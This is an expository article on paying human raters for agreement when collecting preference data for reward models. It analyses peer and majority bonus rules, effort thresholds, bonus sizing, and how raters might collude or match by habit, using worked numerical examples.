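# Paying human raters for agreement when collecting preference data

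## What does it mean to pay raters for matching a co-worker?

Output agreement is a way of paying people for judgements that the buyer cannot check. A rater, someone who judges items for money, sees a preference pair, which is a prompt with two candidate answers. The answers might be two explanations of how a mortgage works, both written by a language model. She clicks on the one she finds better. A co-worker somewhere else judges the same pair, and neither can find out what the other picked. The requester (the company or researcher who buys the judgements and sets the pay) pays each of them a bonus only if their choices match.

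Requesters buy such choices by the thousand to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, or score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues followed this recipe at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The recipe has since become one part of a longer training process, and the labels can also come from AI systems or automatic checks, as *From Approximation to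 Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes.

### From choices to scores

Two careful raters can read the same pair and prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore attach a probability to each pair, where an image-labelling project would attach a correct answer. This probability, the pair's population share, is the fraction of the rater population that would prefer the first answer after careful reading. One rater's choice is a random draw from that population's preferences. With a share of 0.7, a random careful rater picks the first answer seven times in ten. The other three choices are not mistakes, which is a serious problem for an agreement bonus because two careful raters can disagree and miss it.

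The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links shares to scores. If the two answers to a prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and a single score does not measure quality by itself. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred) over all pairs. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

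Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores fits the preference probabilities in the data, the best-fitting reward model reproduces those probabilities. If no set of scores fits, as when most people prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, training finds the closest approximation that the formula allows. In both cases, the model is fitted to the probabilities in the data, however the data were produced, and the data include careless clicks.

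The effect of careless raters is easy to calculate if, as Liu and colleagues assume, they are equally likely to pick either answer. Suppose 90 per cent of careful readers prefer the first answer, but raters click at random on 30 per cent of items. The first answer then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 per cent of the comparisons, and the score gap that fits them shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work in this line, handled the problem by including a constant rate of human error in the formula. A requester who wants to do the same has to guess how often her raters click without reading. A rater who always picks the longer answer does more damage than one who picks at random, because collecting more data doesn't average out her bias.

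### The requester's problem

The effort cost of an item is the value, in money, that a rater places on the time and attention it takes to read the item carefully. For someone who values her time at 9 dollars an hour, two minutes of reading cost 30 cents. If the requester pays a flat 50 cents per item, a rater who reads for two minutes earns 15 dollars an hour, and one who clicks after ten seconds earns 180. Both submit only a click. The requester can log how long the page stayed open, but not whether anybody was reading it.

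The requester also can't easily check the rater's click. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that monitoring every worker's performance would be as much work as doing all the tasks oneself. Liu and colleagues stress that preference pairs typically also have no true label to check against. The quality of the finished language model doesn't help either, because it reflects the work of many raters at once and becomes visible only much later. Some requesters slip in gold questions, whose accepted answers they already know, or audit a sample, but both methods have drawbacks and limits.

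Flat pay rewards right and wrong answers equally, so it gives raters no reason to prefer right ones. Waggoner and Chen (2014) point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that if every answer on a questionnaire earns the same, ticking option (a) every time may be easier than answering truthfully.

### From a guessing game to a pay rule

Rewarding agreement became widely known through the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). A server paired strangers at random, showed both the same image and gave them points whenever they typed the same word. The partners could not communicate and had only the image in common, so the easiest way to match was to type a word that fitted it, although nobody had asked them to describe it. Over four months in 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen people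 who had not played the game judged six labels for each of 20 images. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and found only 0.1 unrelated to it.

The two researchers coined the name "output agreement" in 2008, and it now covers any scheme that pays a bonus when a rater's answer matches other raters' answers on the same item. It is the simplest of the schemes that economists call peer prediction, in which the requester decides what to pay for a report by comparing it with other people's reports.

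The game's success is weaker evidence than it looks that rewarding matches would work for preference pairs. Players could type almost any word, so two of them would seldom match by chance, whereas two raters who click at random on a preference pair match half the time. Players also played for enjoyment, while a rater on her two-hundredth pair of the day needs some other reason to keep reading.

Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, give the pay rules an exact form for questions with two possible answers. The requester assigns an item to at least two raters and announces the base pay, the bonus and the condition for earning the bonus. The raters answer independently. Everyone who answers receives the base pay, and the bonus follows one of two rules:

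- **Peer rule.** For each rater, the requester draws one of the other raters on the item at random and pays the bonus if their answers are the same. The draw need not be mutual: Ana's answer may count against Ben's while Ben's counts against Carla's. A tie cannot arise.
- **Majority rule.** For each rater, the requester counts the answers of all the others on the item, leaving out the rater's own. If more than half of them chose one answer, only that answer earns the bonus. If they split exactly in half, either answer earns it.

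With two raters on an item the rules coincide. With three, a rater whose two co-workers disagree collects the bonus whatever she clicked.

A rater's expected gain from an item is the base pay, plus the bonus times her chance of matching, minus the effort of reading carefully if she does so. In Liu and Chen's model, the base pay is there to get every rater to answer. A rater receives it whether or not she reads, so it doesn't affect how she works, and any incentive to read has to come from the bonus.

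### An equilibrium with two raters

Whether reading is worth a rater's effort depends on what her co-worker does. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each rater, in which no rater can gain by changing only her own. In Liu and Chen's version, each rater knows only her own effort cost, so her strategy must specify what she does at every possible cost. A simpler case with one known cost is enough to show the idea.

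Suppose that Ana and Ben judge the same pair of answers, and that one answer is better and equally likely to be on the left or the right. A careful reader identifies the better answer 80 per cent of the time, and reading carefully has an effort cost of 30 cents. The bonus for matching is 200 cents. Two careful readers match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This figure is plausible, since Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. The table gives Ana's expected bonus minus her effort cost, in cents.

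| Ana's strategy | Ben reads, reports honestly | Ben reads, reports the opposite | Ben clicks at random | Ben always clicks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, reports honestly | 106 | 34 | 70 | 70 |
| Reads, reports the opposite | 34 | 106 | 70 | 70 |
| Clicks at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always clicks left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If Ben reads and reports honestly, Ana does best by doing the same, since honest work earns her 106 cents and the alternatives earn 100 and 34. The same is true for Ben, so honest work by both is an equilibrium. But the margin is small, and with a bonus of 100 cents Ana would earn more by clicking at random (50 cents) than by reading (38 cents). The bonus needed is harder to determine when effort costs differ from rater to rater.

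Besides honest work, the table has an uninformative equilibrium, in which raters match each other without judging the item. If Ben always clicks left, Ana does best to click left as well, and both collect the full bonus for no effort. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) lists this as the known weakness of output agreement and attributes the scheme's continued popularity to its simplicity. It takes experiments to find out whether paid raters actually settle on such a strategy.

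Adding a third rater and using the majority rule makes the requester pay bonuses more often without giving raters any more incentive to read carefully. When all three read carefully, each earns the bonus 84 per cent of the time, and one who switched to random clicking would still earn it 66 per cent of the time. The difference is 18 percentage points, the same as under the peer rule. The additional bonuses all come from cases where the other two raters disagree, because any click then earns the bonus.

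### Effort and honesty

Dasgupta and Ghosh distinguish getting a rater to make an effort from getting her to report honestly what she found. Most earlier work on peer prediction dealt with people who already had an opinion, such as customers who had used a product, and who needed only a reason to report it honestly. A rater has no opinion about a preference pair until she reads it, so the requester must also give her a reason to make the effort.

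The table already includes a case where raters make an effort but answer dishonestly. If Ana and Ben both read carefully and both click on the answer they find worse, each earns 106 cents, as much as in the honest equilibrium, and a reward model trained on their choices would rank answers backwards. Liu and Chen find the same equilibrium in their model. They cite Dasgupta and Ghosh's reply that always misreporting is risky and that raters may prefer to tell the truth when both strategies pay the same. That seems right for two strangers, who would have to come up with the same odd plan without talking.

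A more likely failure is that a rater reports what she expects the co-worker to say. Waggoner and Chen give the example of an ESP Game player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species. With two possible answers, honest reporting is an equilibrium if a rater, whichever answer she finds better, thinks it more likely than not that her co-worker found the same. This condition can fail even when everyone reads carefully. Suppose the longer answer is better in nine pairs out of ten, and all raters know it. Ana finds the shorter answer better in one pair. If raters are 80 per cent accurate, the chance that she is right is only 31 per cent, and the chance that Ben, reading just as carefully, also picked the shorter answer is 38 per cent. Clicking on the longer one raises her chance of the bonus to 62 per cent. If she is going to click on the longer answer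 whatever she finds, she has no reason to spend two minutes reading.

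## How large must the bonus be when raters' effort costs differ?

Ana and Ben had the same effort cost of 30 cents, and the requester knew it. If the other rater read too, reading raised each rater's chance of a match from 50 to 68 per cent, so any bonus above 30/0.18 = 167 cents made careful work an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model also has one known cost for all raters. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) still treats effort costs as fixed.

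The effort needed to compare two responses varies by rater and by item. One rater knows how mortgages work and another has to look up the terms, and the same rater may need ten seconds for two haikus and five minutes for two pieces of code. So no single threshold, such as 167 cents, separates sufficient bonuses from insufficient ones. A higher bonus leads raters to read more of the items, and the requester has to decide how much reading to pay for.

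### A private cost for every item

Liu and Chen model a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. A rater who reads carefully gives the correct answer with probability $P_H$, and one who doesn't gives it with probability $P_L$, which is lower than $P_H$ but at least 0.5. $P_L$ can exceed 0.5 because a glance may be enough to notice that one response breaks off mid-sentence. Raters make mistakes independently, and all have the same $P_H$ and $P_L$.

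Each rater has a new effort cost $c$ for every item, drawn independently from a distribution $F$ that runs from zero to a highest cost $c_{\max}$. $F(c)$ is the probability that the cost is $c$ or less. Before deciding whether to read an item, a rater learns her own cost but not the other raters' costs. She also knows $F$, and in the basic version of the model the requester does too. Liu and Chen suggest that raters could estimate $F$ from experience, but it is a much stronger assumption that a requester new to a task knows it.

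They also assume that $F$ is strictly concave, which means low costs are more common than high ones. The exponential distribution and the positive half of the normal distribution both have this shape.

### The threshold equation

A rater's co-workers cannot see her effort cost, so it doesn't affect their answers or her chance of matching them. If reading is worthwhile for her at a cost of 40 cents, it is also worthwhile at 20 cents, because she gains the same chance of a bonus for less effort. In equilibrium, she therefore reads whenever her cost is below some effort threshold $c^*$ and skips the reading when it is above. Liu and Chen look for equilibria in which all raters use the same threshold, so each rater reads a fraction $F(c^*)$ of her items.

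To find the threshold under the peer rule, let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn co-worker gives the correct answer. A rater who is correct with probability $p$ matches that co-worker with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Reading raises $p$ from $P_L$ to $P_H$, which raises her chance of a match by $(P_H - P_L)(2q - 1)$. With a bonus of $B$, reading is worth its cost if

$$c \le B\,(P_H - P_L)(2q - 1).$$

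The co-worker follows the same threshold, so $q = P_L + (P_H - P_L)F(c^*)$. A rater whose cost is exactly $c^*$ is indifferent between reading and not reading. Putting both facts into the inequality gives Liu and Chen's equation:

$$2(P_H - P_L)F(c^*) + 2P_L - 1 = \frac{c^*}{(P_H - P_L)B}$$

The left side equals $2q - 1$ and measures how much better the co-worker's answer is than a coin toss. It is 0 if the answer is no better than a toss and 1 if the co-worker is always right. As long as it is positive, honest reporting is also the rater's best strategy, whether or not the rater has read the item. The number of raters on the item does not appear because the peer rule counts only one co-worker's answer.

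If $P_L$ is above 0.5, the equation determines a single threshold. Imagine both sides plotted against $c^*$. The right side is a straight line from the origin, and it gets flatter as the bonus rises. The left side starts above it, at $2P_L - 1$, and levels off as it climbs, because $F$ is concave. Such a curve can meet the line only once. If the two have not met by the time $c^*$ reaches $c_{\max}$, every rater reads every item. The smallest bonus that achieves this is

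$$B_{\text{full}} = \frac{c_{\max}}{(2P_H - 1)(P_H - P_L)}.$$

The second factor in the denominator is the accuracy that reading adds. A requester who could compare each answer with the correct one would need a bonus of $c_{\max}/(P_H - P_L)$. The first factor raises the bonus because the requester instead compares each answer with a co-worker's, which may be wrong. If careful readers are right 80 per cent of the time, the bonus has to be 1.67 times as large as with a known answer, and if they are right 60 per cent of the time, five times as large.

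Difficult items require a larger bonus because they take more effort to judge and because careful raters are right less often. Suppose that raters who don't read the items are right half the time. If careful raters are right 90 per cent of the time, the bonus must be 3.1 times the highest effort cost among the raters to get all of them to read carefully. If careful raters are right only 60 per cent of the time, it must be 50 times that cost.

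The formula for full effort contains $c_{\max}$ but not $F$, so a requester who wants every item read needs to know only the highest effort cost. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) likewise notes that the highest possible effort cost is enough to scale the payments in schemes that compare raters across several items. If the requester wants less than full effort, the bonus depends on the whole distribution $F$.

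### One rater's effort raises the reward for another's

A rater's incentive to read depends on both the size of the bonus and how much her co-workers read. With $P_H$ = 0.8 and $P_L$ = 0.55, reading raises her chance of a match by 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 percentage points if the co-worker always reads, but by only 2.5 points if the co-worker never reads. The same bonus therefore justifies six times as much effort when the co-worker always reads.

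This feedback can raise effort well above a low starting level. For example, if the highest cost is 1, $F(c) = \sqrt{c}$ and the bonus is 4, a rater who expects no one else to read will read an item when her cost is below 0.1, which happens on 32 per cent of items. If all raters reason this way, their answers become more reliable, so the threshold rises to 0.26 and they read 51 per cent of items. They read 60 per cent in the next round, and the share eventually settles at 65 per cent.

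With a different distribution of costs, the same feedback can keep raters from reading. Suppose that all costs lie between 0.4 and 0.5, as they might if the pairs were of similar length, and leave everything else unchanged. A rater who expects no reading still has a threshold of 0.1, but every item now costs more than that, so nobody reads. If she expects everyone to read, her threshold is 0.6, and everyone reads. Both outcomes are equilibria at the same bonus. To rule out the one in which nobody reads, the requester would have to offer at least 16, four times as much. Liu and Chen avoid this problem by assuming that $F$ is concave, which guarantees that some items take little enough effort for raters to start reading. Whether costs on preference pairs have that shape is an empirical question.

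At $P_L$ = 0.5, an equilibrium with no effort exists for any distribution of effort costs. If nobody reads, every answer is a coin toss, and reading doesn't help a rater predict the others' answers. In the equation, $2P_L - 1$ is zero and $c^* = 0$ becomes a solution. With a slightly higher $P_L$, unread answers still contain a little information, so raters gain by reading the items that take the least effort. Liu and Chen note in the published version of the paper that raters can also mix honest and reversed answers without reading, which makes their reports uninformative again.

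A second equilibrium with positive effort may exist alongside the idle one at $P_L$ = 0.5, but a low bonus can rule it out. Liu and Chen show that none exists if

$$B < \frac{1}{2f(0)(P_H - P_L)^2},$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of costs at zero, a measure of how common very cheap items are. Take $P_H$ = 0.8 and a density that falls steadily from 1.5 at zero to 0.5 at the highest cost. A bonus of 3.6 times the highest cost then buys no effort at all. A bonus of 4 can get raters to read 31 per cent of items, and 5.56 can get them to read everything. A requester who tried 2 and then 3 might conclude that her raters don't respond to money.

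Liu and Chen prove that raters earn less in the idle equilibrium than in the one with effort, and use this as a reason to focus on the latter. But no rater can move the group from the idle equilibrium to the other alone. *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification* (2023) similarly finds that, under output agreement, neither of two team members gets a larger expected share of the reward by working if the other does not. In the simulations in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), peer prediction also compared poorly with spot checks when everyone made little effort, because the co-workers' answers were mostly noise, but its relative performance improved quickly as effort rose. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, find an idle equilibrium at $P_L$ = 0.5 even under a more elaborate rule that subtracts a penalty for uninformative agreement.

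### What a given bonus buys

This example uses $P_H$ = 0.8, $P_L$ = 0.55 and $F(c) = \sqrt{c}$, with money measured in units of the highest cost. The threshold equation becomes $0.5\sqrt{c^*} + 0.1 = 4c^*/B$, which is quadratic in $\sqrt{c^*}$. For each bonus, the table shows the solution and the resulting outcomes, including the agreement rate (the probability that two raters give the same answer) and, in the last column, how often the majority of three raters is correct.

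| Bonus | Effort threshold | Items read carefully | Agreement rate | Expected bonus per label | Majority of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 38% | 54% | 1.08 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 65% | 59% | 2.36 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 78% | 62% | 3.11 | 84% |
| 6.67 | 1.00 | 100% | 68% | 4.53 | 90% |

With this distribution, the average cost is a third of the highest. If the average is 30 cents, as it was for Ana and Ben, the highest is 90 cents, and full effort requires a bonus of $6. Each rater then expects $4.08 in bonuses per label, nearly fourteen times her average reading cost.

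A rater could collect most of that money without reading. If she ignored the items while all her co-workers read them, she would still match 53 per cent of the time and collect 3.18 dollars per label. Reading adds only 90 cents, which exactly covers the effort cost of the most laborious item. On easier items, she keeps the difference. In general, as one of Liu and Chen's proofs shows, the expected bonus per label is $c^*F(c^*)$ plus the amount that a rater who doesn't read would expect to collect. With two possible answers and fallible raters, the second part is bound to be large, since even a coin toss matches half the time.

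A requester could recover some of this money by lowering the base pay. Liu and Chen's model is little help in deciding how much to lower it, because it leaves out raters' decisions about whether to accept the job.

### How much effort is worth buying?

The requester wants correct labels, and she wants to keep her money. Liu and Chen give her the objective

$$P^c(N,B) - bN - B\,E[N_e(B)],$$

where $N$ is the number of raters on an item, $P^c$ the probability that their majority answer is correct, $b$ the base pay and $E[N_e]$ the expected number of raters who earn the bonus. As written, a correct majority label is worth exactly one unit of money. Later formulations are more flexible. In their sequel, Liu and Chen multiply the payments by a weight, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification*, multiply the accuracy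 by the value that the requester puts on it.

The best bonus depends on how much a correct label is worth to the requester. Suppose three raters judge each item and a correct majority label is worth 50 units, where one unit is the highest effort cost (50 units is 45 dollars in the money version of the example). After paying the bonuses for three labels, the requester is left with 32.3 units at a bonus of 2, 32.9 at 4, 32.7 at 5 and 31.2 at 6.67. The best of these four bonuses is 4, at which raters skip the reading on more than a third of items. If a correct label is worth 100 units, the amounts are 67.9, 73.0, 74.6 and 76.0, so the best of the four is 6.67, at which raters make the full effort. If the bonus can take any value, the best choice is about 3.8 when a correct label is worth 50 units, and full effort becomes optimal once a correct label is worth about 91 units.

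The requester doesn't pay enough to get full effort because she can't target a higher bonus at the items that take a rater more effort. She doesn't know which items those are for each rater, so the increase also goes to raters who were already reading and to raters who match by luck. Raising the bonus from 4 to 6.67 adds 6.5 units to the total bonuses paid per item and makes the majority correct on about one more item in ten. Huang and colleagues find a related effect in a model where all raters have the same effort cost but differ in accuracy. The requester's payoff can fall as the number of highly accurate raters grows, because each additional one adds less to the majority's accuracy while the cost of motivating them may rise sharply.

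A requester who finds it hard to put a price on a correct label can set a target and minimise the spending needed to meet it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) compares payment schemes this way, by the smallest budget that makes a chosen effort level an equilibrium. In the example, a requester who needs the majority label to be right 80 per cent of the time would choose a bonus of 4 and spend 2.36 units per label.

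The best bonus for an arbitrary $F$ is easier to find if the objective is concave in the threshold, because any peak is then the highest one and standard methods find it quickly. For concavity under the peer rule, Liu and Chen require the density $f$ of costs to have a nonnegative second derivative and $cF(c)$ to be convex. They first simplify the objective by dropping the term $2P_L - 1$, which they take to be close to zero, and approximating the majority's accuracy.

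The proof contains a sign error, however. It requires $c/F(c)$, which is proportional to the bonus in the simplified model, to be convex. Liu and Chen derive this from the first condition by differentiating $c^2f' - 2cf + 2F$. They give the derivative as $-c^2f''$, but it is $c^2f''$, and with the correct sign the argument fails. The square-root distribution in the worked example meets both conditions, yet $c/F(c) = c/\sqrt{c} = \sqrt{c}$ is concave. The conclusion does hold for their own example, an exponential distribution with a highest cost of at most twice the mean parameter $1/\lambda$, because $c/F(c)$ is convex there. For other distributions, a requester would do better to calculate the objective over a range of bonuses, which takes a few lines of code.

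### Is the majority rule cheaper?

Liu and Chen claim that the majority rule induces the same effort as the peer rule with a smaller bonus and a smaller total payment. The reasoning is attractive. The majority of several co-workers is usually right more often than any one of them, so reading should do more for a rater's chance of matching it. Their proof guarantees the smaller bonus if the number of raters on the item satisfies

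$$N \ge \frac{-\log(1 - P_H)}{2(P_L - 0.5)^2} + 1.$$

In the example, this means about 323 raters per item, far more than anyone would hire to compare two answers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the claim could still be true for small groups, which are easy to work out exactly.

With three raters it is false, and not only in the example of Ana, Ben and a third rater. A rater's two co-workers are both right with probability $q^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-q)^2$, so reading raises her chance of the bonus by

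$$(P_H - P_L)\left(q^2 - (1-q)^2\right) = (P_H - P_L)(2q - 1),$$

exactly as under the peer rule. The requester needs the same bonus and, because of the ties, pays it more often. With four raters the claim is true, since three co-workers cannot split evenly and their majority is more reliable than one of them. The next table gives the smallest bonus that induces full effort in the example.

| Rule | Raters per item | Bonus needed | Expected bonus per label |
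|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | any number | 6.67 | 4.53 |
| Majority | 3 | 6.67 | 5.60 |
| Majority | 4 | 5.05 | 3.73 |
| Majority | 5 | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Majority | 6 | 4.52 | 3.46 |

With five raters instead of four, the required bonus is the same, but ties can occur again. As the group grows, the required bonus approaches 4, the amount the requester would have to offer if she knew the correct answer.

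The majority rule lowers the bonus per label but doesn't always lower the requester's total. Three labels under the peer rule cost her 13.6 units in bonuses, and four labels under the majority rule cost 14.9. If she settles ties by tossing a coin, the majority of four is right exactly as often as the majority of three, so she pays more for the same accuracy. The majority rule is useful to a requester who was going to buy four or more labels anyway. With five, it cuts the bonuses by about 9 per cent.

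Liu and Chen's formula for the majority rule does not show any of this. They approximate the majority's reliability with a Chernoff bound, an upper limit on how often a vote of many independent raters goes wrong, and defend this as common practice for large groups. In the example, the formula gives a negative bonus with fewer than seven raters. With seven, it gives 72 times the highest cost, whereas the exact figure is 4.52 times. Their proof also assumes a tie pays only for the correct answer, but the rule they define pays for either.

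An earlier paper, *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Chen and Liu, 2013), reaches a different conclusion about group size. It studies a rule that pays raters who submit the consensus answer and pays nobody if there is no consensus. The reward needed for perfect work does not depend on the number of raters, so the smallest group the rule allows, three, is the cheapest. The paper assumes that there are so many possible answers that two wrong ones never coincide, and it considers an equilibrium in which everyone's work is flawless. In that equilibrium, comparing a rater with one co-worker is as good as comparing them with the correct answer, so adding co-workers does not help. In Liu and Chen's equation, too, the peer rule needs no larger bonus than a comparison with the correct answer when $P_H$ = 1 and raters exert full effort. The majority rule helps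 only when careful raters make mistakes, which they surely do on preference pairs.

A requester might also prefer the majority rule because it seems fairer. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* proposes paying raters according to how well their reports predict the consensus of the others, and argues that this is fairer than relying on one co-worker. In the four-rater example with full effort, a rater who gives the correct answer earns the bonus 90 per cent of the time under the majority rule and 80 per cent under the peer rule.

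All these calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. Chen and Golab instead assume that raters who ignore the evidence all report whichever answer seemed more likely beforehand. Raters in the majority share a reward, the others share a penalty, and the requester can adjust the ratio between the two. In one of the paper's cases, five of eleven raters ignore the evidence and the other six are right 55 per cent of the time. No ratio then makes careful work both worth doing and better than ignoring the evidence. The five identical answers need only one matching answer from the other six to form a majority, which happens about 98 per cent of the time. Preference raters who always choose the longer answer would form the same kind of bloc, and a larger bonus for siding with the majority would reward them for doing so.

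## Can raters earn the bonus without judging, and do they?

In the first example, Ana and Ben each earned 94 cents more per item by always clicking left than by reading carefully, because they matched every time instead of 68 per cent of the time. A larger bonus makes this more tempting. Doubling it to 400 cents raises the advantage to 158 cents.

However, raters have to settle on the same rule. Two strangers who each pick a side and stick to it might pick different sides, and then they never match. The requester can make such rules harder to find and can change the pay so that following them earns less.

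### Shuffling the answers

The simplest precaution is to randomize the order of the two answers separately for each rater and record which answer she chose, not which side she clicked. Ana's left-hand answer is then Ben's left-hand answer only half the time. If both always click left, they match on 50 per cent of pairs and earn 100 cents each, slightly less than the 106 cents they would earn by working carefully. If the requester instead shuffles each pair once and shows both raters the same order, they can still match every time by clicking left.

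Shuffling makes this uninformative equilibrium less profitable but doesn't remove it. When Ben always clicks left, he now picks between the two answers at random, so Ana still gains nothing by reading them.

Shuffling the order in which answers appear doesn't stop raters from matching if they follow a rule based on the answers themselves. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will match on every pair. So will two who always choose the answer with more bullet points, or the one whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Raters would have to agree on the alphabet rule in advance, but length is so easy to see that two strangers might well choose it independently.

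If longer answers are usually better, a rater can profit from always choosing the longer one, even if no one else does. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs and Ben reads carefully. If Ana always chooses the longer answer, she matches him 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the time. Reading raises this to 68 per cent, so the bonus has to be at least 30/0.06 = 500 cents to cover her effort, three times the 167 cents that would be enough if her only alternative were guessing. If the longer answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs, Ana matches Ben just as often without reading, and no bonus will persuade her to read.

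### Deducting the agreement that comes from habit

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction that uses all the other items a rater judges. If Ana clicks left on everything, the requester can see this in her other answers and work out how often her habits alone would produce a match.

To score Ana on a pair that Ben has also judged, the requester first gives her one point if their answers agree. She then takes some other pairs that Ana judged and Ben did not, and finds the fraction $x$ on which Ana chose the first answer. "First" is simply a label that the requester attaches to one answer in each pair. Ben's fraction $y$ comes from an equal number of pairs that he judged and Ana did not. Two people who tossed coins with these frequencies would agree with probability $xy + (1-x)(1-y)$, and the requester deducts this from the point:

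$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{same answer}] - \big(xy + (1-x)(1-y)\big)$$

If Ana chose the first answer on six of ten other pairs and Ben on seven of ten, the deduction is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Ana earns 0.46 points for a match and loses 0.54 for a mismatch. The two sets of other pairs must not overlap, because the raters' answers to shared pairs would be correlated, and the deduction would cancel part of their reward for agreement that came from reading the answers.

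Raters who always choose the first answer now score zero. They agree every time, but $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so the deduction is also 1. Raters who toss coins also average zero, even if the coins are biased. Careful raters score higher. For example, if the first answer is better in half of all pairs, raters who are right 80 per cent of the time agree with probability 0.68. The deduction is 0.50, so they score 0.18 on average.

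More generally, if raters are right with probability $p$ and the first answer is better in a fraction $\pi$ of pairs, careful raters expect

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - \big(a^2 + (1-a)^2\big) = 2(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $a = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$ is the fraction of pairs on which a careful rater chooses the first answer. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed version of the right-hand side lacks the factor of 2 and would give 0.09 in the example.) The score shrinks when the better answer is easy to predict. If the first answer is better in nine pairs out of ten, careful raters score only 0.065, because habit alone would make them agree most of the time.

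On balanced pairs, the correction doesn't change the reward for reading. With a careful co-worker, a rater gains 0.18 points by reading instead of tossing a coin, just as she gained 18 percentage points under the plain rule, so she still needs at least 167 cents per point to make reading worthwhile. But the requester no longer pays for lucky matches. At 200 cents per point, a careful rater expects 36 cents per label, compared with 136 under the plain rule. Individual scores can be negative, however. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody owes money, which would raise the expected payment to 236 cents. A requester could instead deduct negative scores from the base pay, if it is large enough.

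Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this score, and that no other equilibrium pays the raters more. One other equilibrium, in which everybody reads carefully and reports the opposite of what they conclude, pays as much. The first proof requires each of a rater's answers to enter the same number of deductions. It also requires that a rater can't tell which of her items the requester will compare with a weaker co-worker's answers, since she would put less effort into those. The second proof requires that raters can't tell items apart before they put in effort. This is plausible in the paper's example, where students grade anonymous solutions to one homework problem, but much less plausible for preference pairs, because raters can see at a glance which answer is longer.

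There is still an equilibrium in which no one makes an effort and everyone scores zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the requester can eliminate it by adding trusted raters who always read and report honestly. Any positive chance of being compared with one of them is enough, and the requester doesn't need to know who they are. However, the proof assumes that she can raise the pay per point as far as necessary. If one co-worker in twenty is trusted and the others don't read, reading gains Ana 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 points, so the requester would have to offer about 33 dollars per point to cover 30 cents of effort. If some pairs take less effort than others, a smaller amount could get raters to start reading the easiest ones, and each rater would then have more careful co-workers to match.

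### Collusion that the deduction misses

Liu and Chen adopted this score for *Sequential Peer Prediction* because collusion pays too well under plain output agreement. In their method, the requester also learns the bonus from the raters' answers. An appendix describes a collusion scheme that still works, in which the raters agree to give one answer on odd-numbered items and the other on even-numbered items. They match every time, and each gives both answers equally often, so the deduction is only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Everyone scores 0.5 for no effort, nearly three times what careful raters score. No rater gains by breaking the scheme on one item, because she loses the match while her co-workers' even split keeps the deduction at 0.5.

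The maximum possible score is 0.5, as Liu and Chen state, only if both raters have the same answer frequencies. Raters can score higher under the task assignment that Liu and Chen use as an example. Four workers receive items 1 and 2, items 1 and 3, items 2 and 4, and items 3 and 4. Suppose they agree to choose the first answer on items 1 and 2 and the second answer on items 3 and 4. The two workers on item 1 then match, and they give opposite answers on their remaining items, 2 and 3. The expected agreement based on those remaining answers is zero, so nothing is deducted and both score a full point. The same happens on the other three items.

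Liu and Chen's remedy is to assign items at random and shuffle the labels and identification numbers of both workers and items, so that raters can't tell which items are odd-numbered. They then consider only collusion in which everyone reports the same label throughout. The remedy is incomplete for preference pairs, because raters can still coordinate using a rule based on the text of the two answers.

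"Always choose the longer answer" is such a rule. Suppose the requester tosses a coin to decide which answer in each pair to call the first. The longer answer is then the first in about half of all pairs, so raters who always choose it pick the first answer with a frequency of about 0.5. They match every time and score 0.5, like the odd-and-even colluders. At 200 cents per point, each earns 100 cents, while a careful rater keeps 6 cents after subtracting the cost of her effort, a difference of 94 cents, the same as under plain output agreement.

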